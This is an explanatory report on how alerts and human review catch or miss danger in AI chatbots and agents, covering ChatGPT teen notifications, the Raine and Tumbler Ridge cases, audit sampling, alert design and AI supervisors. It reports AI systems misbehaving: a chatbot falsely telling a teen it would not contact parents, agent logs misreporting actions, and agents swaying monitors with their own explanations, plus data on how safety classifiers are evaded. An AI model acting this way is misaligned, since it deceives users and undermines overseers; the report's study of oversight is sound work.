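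Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that looked like the practised ones. So planted messages that say "I want to kill myself" might not help a counsellor recognise the warning sign when a boy mentions giving away his guitar. The practice cases should include hints, coded language and harmful replies by the AI.

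Most other attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Forcing them to wait before answering didn't solve the problem, which is a reason not to add a five-second delay to an "approve" button. Another review, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, describes seven earlier experiments in which detection improved only when people had short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, but false alarms also increased.

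### The alert that might have mattered

Any alert that software withholds might have saved someone. PSNet reports that makers of hospital systems have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear being sued if a patient is harmed without a warning. A school would have the same fear, and when a child's life is at stake, pointing out that staff are tired is not enough to answer it.

Suppose a counsellor gets 100 alerts a week, 10 of them real, and notices 70% of the real ones, so she finds seven. The school considers removing the 70 lowest-scoring alerts, which contain only one real case. She would then have to notice at least 78% of the remaining nine to find seven again. If her attention improves to 85%, she finds between seven and eight on average, and pupils are slightly safer even though one real case is hidden. If it improves only to 75%, she finds fewer than seven, and the school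 should keep the alerts.

Nobody knows these percentages for counsellors. The Dutch trial suggests the gain can be real, but results from the English mammogram readers suggest that some people lose no accuracy over a long run of cases. A school could measure its own counsellors' percentages by planting test cases before and after the change.

Another problem with the objection is that people often don't read all the alerts when nobody removes any. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found reports of nurses deliberately switching off or avoiding alarms that had worn them out, much as some users switch off an agent's permission requests. This suppresses the important alerts along with the rest. If the school filters the alerts instead, it can leave the most urgent category untouched, move the others to a daily list, and have someone check a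 sample of what it held back.

A parent who gets two alerts a year has plenty of attention for both, so fatigue is a weak reason to hold one back. Better reasons are that a false alarm would frighten her and that her child would lose privacy.

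## Finding the conversations that were missed

A missed conversation produces no alert, so a school usually learns of it another way, such as from a friend who speaks up or a parent who searches a phone, and sometimes only after a death. Until then, a system that misses half its cases can look much like one that has few cases to find.

### Where cases get lost

The sensitivity figure in a vendor's brochure covers only the software. An alert helps only if the software flags the conversation, the alert arrives, and the recipient reads it in time, judges it correctly and acts. An end-to-end miss is a conversation that needed attention but didn't lead anyone to act, whichever step failed.

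This table follows 1,000 conversations that need attention. The success rates are invented, and each applies only to the conversations that passed the previous step.

| Step | Success rate | Cases lost | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flags the conversation | 95% | 50 | 950 |
| The alert arrives | 98% | 19 | 931 |
| The recipient reads it in time | 90% | 93 | 838 |
| The recipient judges it correctly and acts | 85% | 126 | 712 |

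The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 71%. The vendor could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 95% while the whole system misses 29% of cases. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would help 30 more people. Getting recipients to read 99% of alerts in time, perhaps by phoning anyone who hasn't opened one, would instead help 71 more.

### Testing ChatGPT's alerts from outside

Parents can't measure these rates, but an outside organisation can pose as a teenager in trouble and check whether an alert arrives. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for families, describes a test of this kind from autumn 2026 in *ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and study features for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August. The testers had run a large set of test messages in July and early August, and they ran them again after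 the launch.

They also tested how much it takes to trigger an alert. They created more than a dozen free teen accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account. On each teen account, a tester played one of four characters, whose problems were suicidal thoughts, self-harm, restricted eating and purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received a notification, either within the hour that OpenAI aims for or later.

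The longer tests did produce a few. Each test used one account, registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand which messages warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages sent | 990 | 450 |
| Messages that warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Notifications to the parent | 2 | 2 |
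| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

A message that warrants a hotline number doesn't always warrant a call to a parent, and a mother doesn't need 251 alerts about one child, so 4 out of 792 isn't a fair measure of how many cases the system caught. But a delay of three days is a miss for most practical purposes. The two later notifications didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it had happened that afternoon or the night before. OpenAI didn't repeat either notification, though the testers kept raising the same topics.

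The testers say some mental health apps for teenagers did much better. On those apps, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment and replied that notifications can't work until a parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. It has since added this to its help pages. The testers found that some of their new accounts had been linked that long and others had not. They stood by their interpretation but didn't say how many accounts were in each group.

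The number of eligible accounts matters a good deal. If the system alerts parents to half of such conversations, the chance of no alerts at all would be one in 16 with four eligible accounts, but about one in 8,000 with 13. Even so, a father who links the accounts because he is worried about tonight would want to know that the alerts don't work yet.

### Does account history drive the alerts?

The testers concluded that notifications seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a disclosure is. If they are right, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without her parents getting a notification.

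The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that alerts failed. The accounts that produced notifications differed from the new ones in several ways besides their history. They appear to have been paid accounts, while the new ones were free, and they had presumably passed the three-hour mark long before. They also sent far more messages. Suppose every serious message had the same 0.4% chance of causing an alert, whatever came before it. An account that sent 541 of them would get about two alerts, while 13 new accounts that sent 30 each would together have about a one-in-five chance of getting none. Nobody would design an alert system that way, but message volume alone could produce a similar pattern.

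The dates don't fit the theory very well either. The testers describe these accounts as having weeks of history. But the later suicide notification came from a test on 28 August, only three days after the second round of testing began, and the eating disorder notification came from a test on 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts for that topic.

OpenAI uses trained reviewers to check flags before it notifies a parent, so a missing alert could mean that the software never flagged the conversation, that a reviewer dismissed the flag, or that the alert didn't arrive. A reviewer who saw several similar stories on new accounts might even have recognised a test. Only OpenAI could tell from its records which of these happened. The testers have asked it to publish what triggers a notification and how long one should take.

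A better experiment would link every account for at least a week, fill half of them with sensitive conversations and the rest with homework conversations, and then send the same disclosure from each.

The test also found failures in ChatGPT's replies. On one linked account with notifications on, the chatbot told the supposed teenager that it wouldn't contact parents. Of the 201 different test messages that warranted a crisis resource, 74% got one after the launch, compared with 77% before. OpenAI's notifications to parents cover what the teenager discusses, so they wouldn't alert a parent to a reply that left out a crisis resource.

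### Adam Raine

In at least two cases, OpenAI's software reportedly flagged a user well before anyone died, but no alert reached anyone outside the company in time. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His parents say they learned what he had discussed with ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after his death.

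These are the family's allegations, not findings by a court. If the figures are right, a badly chosen threshold can't explain why his parents weren't alerted, because even a strict threshold of 0.9 would have produced 23 flags. The system had no step for notifying them after a flag. In terms of the table above, the flagging software may have worked, but the success rate for delivery was zero. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after he died.

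The complaint also suggests that scoring messages one at a time can miss a user in danger. On the last night, Adam uploaded a photograph that showed what he was about to do, and his parents say OpenAI's moderation tool scored it 0% for self-harm. Software that counted flags across his whole account would still have had months of rising counts to use.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in its reply to the court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

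A court may have to weigh those points when it considers the cause of his death, but they don't answer the question about escalation. Those 100 suggestions went only to Adam, who could ignore them, and not to anyone who could sit with him.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It later added a way to notify someone the user knows, which had been missing. Parents can now get notifications if their child agrees to link accounts, and adults can name a trusted contact.

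### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her but didn't refer her, because it found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

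How the company reached that decision is in dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed calling the police and management decided against it. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the victims' lawyers' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

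Newer complaints also allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon also denied that public relations played any part.

A second failure gets less attention. After the ban, the shooter opened another account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after the police released her name. A better detector would have helped with this account but not with the first, which a person decided not to escalate.

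OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The company argues in court that it had no duty to warn anyone, and on 18 November it asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits.

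More evidence should come out soon. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge ordered most of the shooter's chat logs to be released on 8 December, with passages about weapons and explosives withheld for now. The ruling was about secrecy and did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The logs may show what the reviewers could have seen, but probably not why the company decided as it did. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

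According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI's criteria for calling the police now cover users who may be dangerous even if they don't mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses for violence.

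According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. That is easy to say in hindsight. To judge the looser criteria, we also need to know how many other accounts OpenAI would refer and how many of those belong to people who would never hurt anyone, but the letter includes neither figure.

### Reading a random sample

An organisation can learn what its system misses before a tragedy happens. The simplest way is to have someone read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

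Suppose an auditor reads n of them and finds no missed cases. If the true share of missed cases is p, the chance of finding none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who reads n randomly chosen unflagged conversations and finds no missed cases can be 95% confident that the share of missed cases is below about 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, that limit is about 0.1%, which still allows for about 1,000 missed cases in a million unflagged conversations.

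Whether 1,000 missed conversations is a lot depends on how many the software caught. Suppose it correctly flagged 450 in the same period. Its sensitivity would be 31% (450 out of 1,450) if it missed 1,000, and 90% if it missed 50. An audit that finds no misses in 3,000 conversations is consistent with both. To lower the limit to 100 missed conversations, the auditor would have to read 30,000 and find no misses, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

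The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every missed case, but people are bad at noticing things they rarely see. If she notices only 70% of them, her 3,000 readings are equivalent to about 2,100 perfect ones, and the upper limit on missed cases rises from 1,000 to about 1,400.

The organisation should also sample the flags its reviewers dismissed. An audit of unflagged conversations would not have found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, because the software had flagged it. Real cases are also much more common among dismissed flags. In the imaginary school from the discussion of thresholds, a second stage dismissed about 70 of 100 flags a week, including one in twenty of the real cases. About one in 110 dismissed flags was therefore a real case, compared with one in 4,900 of the school's lowest-scoring conversations.

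### Looking just below the threshold

If the software gives each conversation a score, the auditor can spend more of her time on those that scored just below the cutoff for a flag. In one version of that school's rule, the counsellor saw only conversations that scored 0.10 or more. Each week, four of the 70 conversations just below that cutoff needed attention, compared with one of the 4,900 that scored lower.

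Suppose a member of staff can read 35 unflagged conversations a week. She will find an average of two missed cases a week if she picks them all from the group of 70, but only one about every 140 weeks if she picks them all from the 4,900.

This kind of sampling helps pupils directly and shows whether the threshold is too high, but the results need to be weighted before anyone uses them to estimate the total number of missed cases. Suppose she reads 25 conversations from the first group and 10 from the second. Each conversation she reads represents 2.8 in the first group or 490 in the second, so she has to count each missed case she finds as that many. One chance find among the low scores would add 490 to that week's estimate, so she should pool the results over a school year.

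Even a year of reading ten low-scoring conversations a week is too little to estimate closely how many cases were missed. If she reads 400 over 40 weeks and finds no missed cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1,470 among that year's 196,000 low-scoring conversations, while the true number in this example is 40.

The strangest failures will also be among the low-scoring conversations. If the Raines' account is accurate, their son's last photograph scored zero, so reviewers reading only conversations just below the threshold would not have found it.

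### Planting test cases

Real cases are rare, so it takes less work to measure sensitivity with made-up ones. Staff write conversations that ought to raise an alert, put them through the live system from test accounts, and count how many it flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its sensitivity on cases like these is probably between 82% and 95%. A random audit would require reading tens of thousands of conversations to get an equally precise estimate.

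Common Sense Media used this method from outside. The company itself can learn more from it, because it can see where each planted case stopped. If 95 of the 100 produce a flag but only 60 produce an alert, the company should look at its reviewers before it buys a better model.

The result is only as reliable as the test cases. People who write them tend to make the danger too obvious, and single messages are easier to handle than conversations. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's own tests of the chatbot's replies gave GPT-4o, the model their son used, a score of 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message. The score was 73.5% when the tests ran over several turns.

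A school's test set should include long conversations, hints, jokes that turn serious, and conversations in the languages its pupils speak at home. It should also include bad behaviour by the AI, such as a tutor telling a pupil to keep a secret. For an agent, a technician can plant a forbidden command in a copy of the system, where the command can't do damage.

Staff need to replace the cases regularly, since developers will otherwise tune the software until it catches exactly those. Other staff can play the parents on the linked accounts.

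### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same trick works with two detectors that both scan every conversation. If the first finds n₁ real cases, the second finds n₂, and m of those are the same, then the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a word list finds 60 real cases, a model finds 90, and 45 appear in both sets. The list found half of the model's cases, so it presumably found half of all cases, which makes the total 120. Together the detectors found 105, so they missed about 15.

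The whole argument depends on the assumption behind "presumably". The method assumes that the second detector is as likely to catch a case the first one missed as a case the first one caught. That is rarely true, because both will catch a pupil who writes plainly about suicide and both may miss one who only hints at it.

For example, suppose there are really 200 cases. A hundred are explicit, and each detector catches 90% of them. The other hundred are hints, of which the list catches 10% and the model 50%. On average, the list finds 100 cases and the model finds 140, and both find 86 of the same cases. The formula estimates a total of 163, which would mean both detectors missed about nine cases, when they actually missed 46.

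The estimate from detectors like these is best treated as a minimum. It is more accurate when the two detectors work in very different ways, and a source outside the software would help even more. A school could compare the pupils its software flagged with those whom teachers and friends brought to the counsellor, although the latter may be the pupils whose distress is easiest to see.

The method doesn't work on a cascade, because the model reads only the conversations that the keywords flag. A company with a cascade would have to run the model on a sample of all its conversations, as the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash did with a second language model.

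### The cost to privacy

Somebody has to read 3,000 private conversations to check a random sample of that size, even if the check finds nothing. Nearly all of them come from people who gave no cause for concern, and who will have written about their parents' divorce, their debts and who they fancy. Removing names only partly protects them, because in a small school a detail such as a stepfather's job can identify a pupil.

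Privacy is a reason to start with planted cases, which intrude on nobody, and then re-read dismissed flags, which a reviewer has already seen. After that, a second model can scan the unflagged conversations and pass on only the doubtful ones, which greatly reduces human reading. Of these checks, though, only a random sample can turn up a danger nobody thought to look for. That may justify reading a few hundred random conversations a year, but probably not tens of thousands.

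Reading users' conversations is much easier to defend when they have consented, as the users in the Ash audit had. But people with something to hide may be the least likely to agree, and an audit of volunteers can't show what the software misses among everyone else. Some companies have also made promises that limit what they can do. OpenAI tells users of Trusted Contact that no human reviewer will see a conversation unless the user has first received a notice, so it couldn't have those reviewers read unflagged conversations at random without breaking that promise.

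The auditor should be someone who doesn't know the pupils, and should keep counts instead of transcripts, because records can reach people they were never meant for. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI cited the American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

An auditor may also find a pupil who needs help that day, and adding them to the count isn't enough. The school has to decide beforehand who will contact that pupil, and tell all pupils that auditors will pass on the name of anyone they find in danger.

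## Designing the alert and the review screen as use grows

Even a timely alert fails if the person who opens it can't tell what happened or what to do next. A usable alert includes what the software detected, when it happened, a confidence estimate, a passage or summary to judge the alert by, one next step, and a way to respond.

Parents seem to want messages of this kind. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 24 parents 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, including one where the child asked about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better. Most parents wanted an immediate notice, such as a text, when their child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. One parent in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) wanted an overview of "what the chat was about, what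 was getting inappropriate, and what was flagged". But a parent who likes a detailed alert won't necessarily act on it any better.

The time shown in the alert should be when the conversation took place, which some of ChatGPT's alerts to parents left out. A raw score poorly conveys how sure the system is, because few scores match real frequencies. A school that keeps records can instead write "about one in three alerts like this turns out to be serious". Because an honest figure will lead some parents to ignore the alert, the next step should be small enough to take even if the alert is probably false, such as knocking on a bedroom door rather than calling an ambulance.

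Alerts about an AI agent need slightly different information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the outcome at stake, asking a question the reader can answer in one line, listing the options, recommending one, and explaining why the system can't decide. A shop supervisor might read: "The agent is ready to refund £480 to a customer without a receipt. Approve, refuse or ask for proof of purchase?" The agent has to wait for the answer, because otherwise a refusal may arrive after the money has been sent. The recommendation could also sway the supervisor, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests having people record their own view before they see the agent's.

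A "not a concern" button closes harmless cases quickly and lets the school count its false alerts. But a father may press it too readily when the alert feels like an accusation. In serious categories, a reviewer should see his answer and ask him whether he has spoken to his daughter. Developers also shouldn't feed such answers straight into training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if developers count a tired person's approval as success, the system may learn to produce reports that are easy to approve.

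### Transcript or summary

A transcript lets a mother judge the context and see what the chatbot replied, but it also shows her everything her son wrote about his friends, his crush and her. Trusted Contact avoids this by leaving the conversation out. Experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* worried that constant oversight by parents would undermine teenagers' openness, and a teenager who expects his mother to read everything may stop writing anything worth flagging.

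A short passage is a reasonable compromise. It could contain the flagged message and just enough around it to show whether it came from a story or a joke. The right amount will vary with the child's age, and the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted controls that varied with age too. If the concern is the AI's conduct, the alert can quote the AI's reply and leave out most of what the child wrote.

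A summary reveals less than a passage, but it makes part of the judgement for the reader. Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured this with 278 people and four Amazon products in *First Impressions* (2026). Each person rated a product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. In some cases, the summary was positive and the reviews negative, or the reverse.

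The source people read first anchored their opinion. Reviews could change an opinion formed from a summary, but a summary couldn't change one formed from reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the reviews, and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which summaries influenced readers most when they were negative and seen first. Choosing a dog leash for a friend is very different from reading about a daughter's safety, but an alert is also usually a negative summary that the reader sees first. The conversation passage should therefore come before the summary, or at least be one tap away. Readers' opinions of a summary are a poor guide to its quality, since people in the experiment rated summaries that stressed harms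 as more useful than those that stressed benefits.

According to *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a useful summary of a conversation has to be faithful and complete, and language models' summaries typically contain errors. For example, the summary "Your daughter asked which pills are dangerous together" could be accurate but incomplete if it left out that her grandfather had just mixed up his tablets.

### Two alerts for one case

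Suppose that Maya, who is 15, is using her school's AI tutor at home. At 9:40 on a Tuesday evening, she writes that she has given Leo her sketchbooks and that it will be easier for everyone after Friday. The tutor praises her generosity and goes back to fractions. A model flags the message, and a reviewer at the school's crisis service reads the conversation and decides to tell her mother. A poor alert would be:

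> SAFETY NOTICE: High-risk self-harm content on your child's account (score 0.87). Please review your family settings.

A better one would be:

> Please check on Maya now.
>
> At 9:40 this evening, Maya told her AI tutor that she had given away her sketchbooks and that it would be "easier for everyone after Friday". She may be thinking about suicide, or there may be an ordinary explanation. A trained reviewer has read the conversation. About one in three alerts like this turns out to be serious.
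>
> Go and see her, and ask what she meant. If she is in immediate danger, call the emergency services.
>
> The tutor did not recognise the warning sign or offer help. We have paused it and told the school.
>
> Reply: I'm with her / I can't reach her / Not a concern

The poor alert could leave Maya's mother looking through a settings page while Maya is alone upstairs. She might read 0.87 as an 87% chance of suicide, and she can't tell whether Maya wrote the message tonight or last week. The better alert gives Maya less privacy because it quotes her. Her mother's phone should hide the text until she unlocks it, so that Maya's brother can't read it when the phone is on the kitchen table.

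A school could test the wording by showing each version to a few dozen parents and asking what they would do in the next five minutes.

### What a supervisor sees on the screen

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to check dozens of steps instead of one remark. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of screens for checking those steps, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent browsed the web to answer questions or place orders.

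The standard screen listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it wordy and missed small but important errors. In one case, the log recorded three items added to a shopping cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

In the second study, participants caught 39% of the agent's wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps and 65% when they saw a checklist. The checklist showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family wanted no guest passes with its museum membership. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often gave as their reason that the agent's process looked reasonable.

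The third study tested an improved checklist that linked each item to its evidence. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the checklist, compared with 271 on the standard screen. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% on the standard screen, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the checklist, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

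The green ticks may have contributed to this. The checklist ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. A supervisor's screen should show what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find, and shouldn't put a tick beside anything that only the agent has checked.

### A to-do list for forum moderators

ReachOut, an Australian mental health service for young people, tried a different design in 2016. Its forum for 14- to 25-year-olds relied on staff and trained young volunteers. Milne and colleagues gave them software that sorted every new message into four levels:

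- Green messages could be left to the community.
- Amber messages needed a moderator only if nobody else replied.
- Red messages needed an answer as soon as possible.
- Crisis messages suggested that someone was at risk of harm.

A sidebar listed the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator had answered, so moderators could see what remained to be done without getting a separate alert for each message. Forum members could also add urgent messages to the list in case the software had missed them.

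The service launched the software in August 2016 without guidance and trained all moderators in November. The table compares the four years before the launch with the eleven months after the training.

| Label | Answered by a moderator, before | Answered, after training | Median time to answer, before | Median time, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 33.6% | 44.1% | 38 min | 33 min |
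| Amber | 65.2% | 60.2% reported (76.5% from the counts) | 2 h 9 min | 30 min |
| Red | 75.8% | 80.1% | 2 h 10 min | 26 min |
| Crisis | 80.6% | 81.6% | 2 h 23 min | 29 min |

Crisis response times fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 29 minutes, but it's unclear how much of that fall the triage software caused. The paper's summary reports that the software made no significant contribution for crisis messages once the analysis allowed for how busy the forum and its moderators were, while the main text reports a significant one. Both report that the software didn't significantly change whether a crisis message got an answer at all.

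New volunteers also joined around the time of the training, and the number of active moderators was the strongest predictor of a fast reply. Most of the improvement came before the new volunteers arrived, when the median reply time for crisis messages fell to 47 minutes, but that median is based on only 30 answered messages. The software and the extra moderators probably both helped.

Another problem with the amber result is that the reported fall in the share of messages answered is probably a mistake. Milne and colleagues put the fall at five percentage points, and suggest that moderators were following their instructions to leave amber messages to the community where possible. But their paper also gives a count of 5,322 answered messages out of 6,955, which is 76.5%. Their statistical analysis of response times uses the same count, and in their analysis of response rates, amber messages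 became more likely to get an answer.

Training seems to have helped. The share of red messages that got an answer dropped from 75.8% to 65.5% between the launch and the training, then rose to 80.1% after the training. A school should train its staff before it switches on a new review screen.

The response times cover only messages that a moderator answered, and nearly one in five crisis messages never got a moderator's reply. The software assigned all the labels, so an urgent message it marked green counts as green. The study also did not measure whether faster replies helped the young people who received them.

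### Ten times the conversations

At its busiest, ReachOut's forum had 1,063 messages from ordinary members in a week. AI services can grow far beyond that without hiring anyone. Suppose a group of schools has 10,000 AI conversations a day, and the software flags 1% of them with a precision of 10%. Two reviewers each spend five hours a day on flags, at five minutes per flag, so they can read 120 a day. Now suppose use grows tenfold, while precision and the number of reviewers stay the same.

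| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Flags a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags a day | 10 | 100 |
| Flags the reviewers can read | 120 | 120 |
| Unread flags after five days | 0 | 4,400 |

When flags arrive faster than people can read them, the queue after t days is:

queue = (flags a day − flags read a day) × t

If the reviewers read flags in order of arrival, a flag that arrives at the end of the fifth day will wait about 37 working days. To fit every correct flag into 120 reviews, the software would have to raise its precision from 10% to 83% without missing any more of the conversations it should flag.

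A mother who gets alerts about one child gets no more of them when other families join. The extra alerts go to the people who serve everyone, such as trained reviewers, the school counsellor and the supervisor of a company's agents.

### Grouping flags and hiring reviewers

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to group each person's flags into one case. Suppose the 1,000 daily flags come from 400 pupils, 40 of whom need attention. Grouping gives reviewers 400 cases instead of 1,000 flags, but each case takes longer to review than a single flag, perhaps seven minutes. The two reviewers can read about 85 cases a day, so they still receive nearly five times as many as they can read.

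For agents, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes at once. This makes it easier to see how the actions fit together. Batch review works only for actions that someone can undo, because the supervisor sees them afterwards. The supervisor can also approve a terrible change along with many sensible ones, because one approval covers the whole batch.

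The schools could also hire more reviewers. At seven minutes each, 400 cases a day would take about 47 hours and need nine or ten reviewers instead of two. The cost rises in proportion to use, so a company that plans for ten times as many users should budget for ten times as much reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

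### Letting AI check first

An AI pre-reviewer is a model that checks a flag or an agent's work before a person does. It costs much less than a human reviewer, but it can be too lenient or too strict, and details of how the material is presented can affect which way it errs.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements, such as a low price. A customer review that exposed the mistake was always visible. The researchers varied the work trace, a written account of the steps the recommending assistant claimed to have taken. In the longest version, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the wrong recommendations broke.

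A confident trace made the models more suspicious. When the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, a detailed trace cut misses from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, that would mean 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The detailed trace is therefore worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

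That ratio applies when half of the cases are bad. If b is the share of cases that are bad, the break-even ratio is:

15 × (1 − b) / b

One case in ten in the schools' queue is real. If the models' error rates carried over, a pre-reviewer without the trace would pass on about 180 of the 400 cases a day, and one with the trace would pass on 256. With the trace, the pre-reviewer would catch one more real case about every two days but raise 76 more false alarms a day, so the trace would be worth including only if a miss were more than 135 times as bad as a false alarm. The error rates come from restaurant tasks, so a school would have to measure its own.

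About 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review helped all five models. Qwen3-Next-80B, the model most affected by the trace, rejected 96% of correct recommendations with the longest trace, and 65% once the names were added. Its confidence was about the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so a confidence cutoff wouldn't have helped. The trace barely affected the two Claude Opus models, with or without names.

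A designer should label every piece of evidence with the person or action it concerns, and consider leaving out the agent's own account. Anthropic leaves it out in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier that checks the agent's actions receives what the user wrote and what the agent did, but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse.

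Estimates of how much this classifier misses vary widely. Anthropic's published figures are 17% or lower, including 7%, after improvements, on synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account on besthub.dev, reports that an outside stress test found a miss rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. That test deliberately varied how clearly the user had worded the request and how much damage the agent could do. Anthropic found that its classifier handled vague permission worst, so the 81% figure isn't absurd.

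Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to important systems. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) applies a similar rule in healthcare. Its AI reviewers can send a high-risk case to a clinician even when they are more than 90% confident in their answer.

### Watching an agent as it works

A pre-reviewer for an agent often has to decide while the task is under way. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled recalls and corrected stock records. An AI supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one per task, without knowing whether the task would otherwise succeed.

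To measure the effect, the researchers replayed the rest of each task five times with the supervisor's action and five times with the agent's original one. They used 62 tasks that were heading for failure and 25 heading for success.

| AI supervisor | Failing tasks in which it stepped in | Rise in success on failing tasks | False alarms on 25 good tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 |
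| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened on nearly every failing task, but even the best one rescued fewer than half of them. This suggests such a supervisor could be more useful for pausing the agent and calling a person than for choosing the correction.

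GPT-6.1 Sol came last even though it was among the best at explaining failures afterwards. When it was given the full record of a task and the fact that the task had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points. During live tasks, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. Good incident reports are therefore not a sound basis for choosing a live supervisor.

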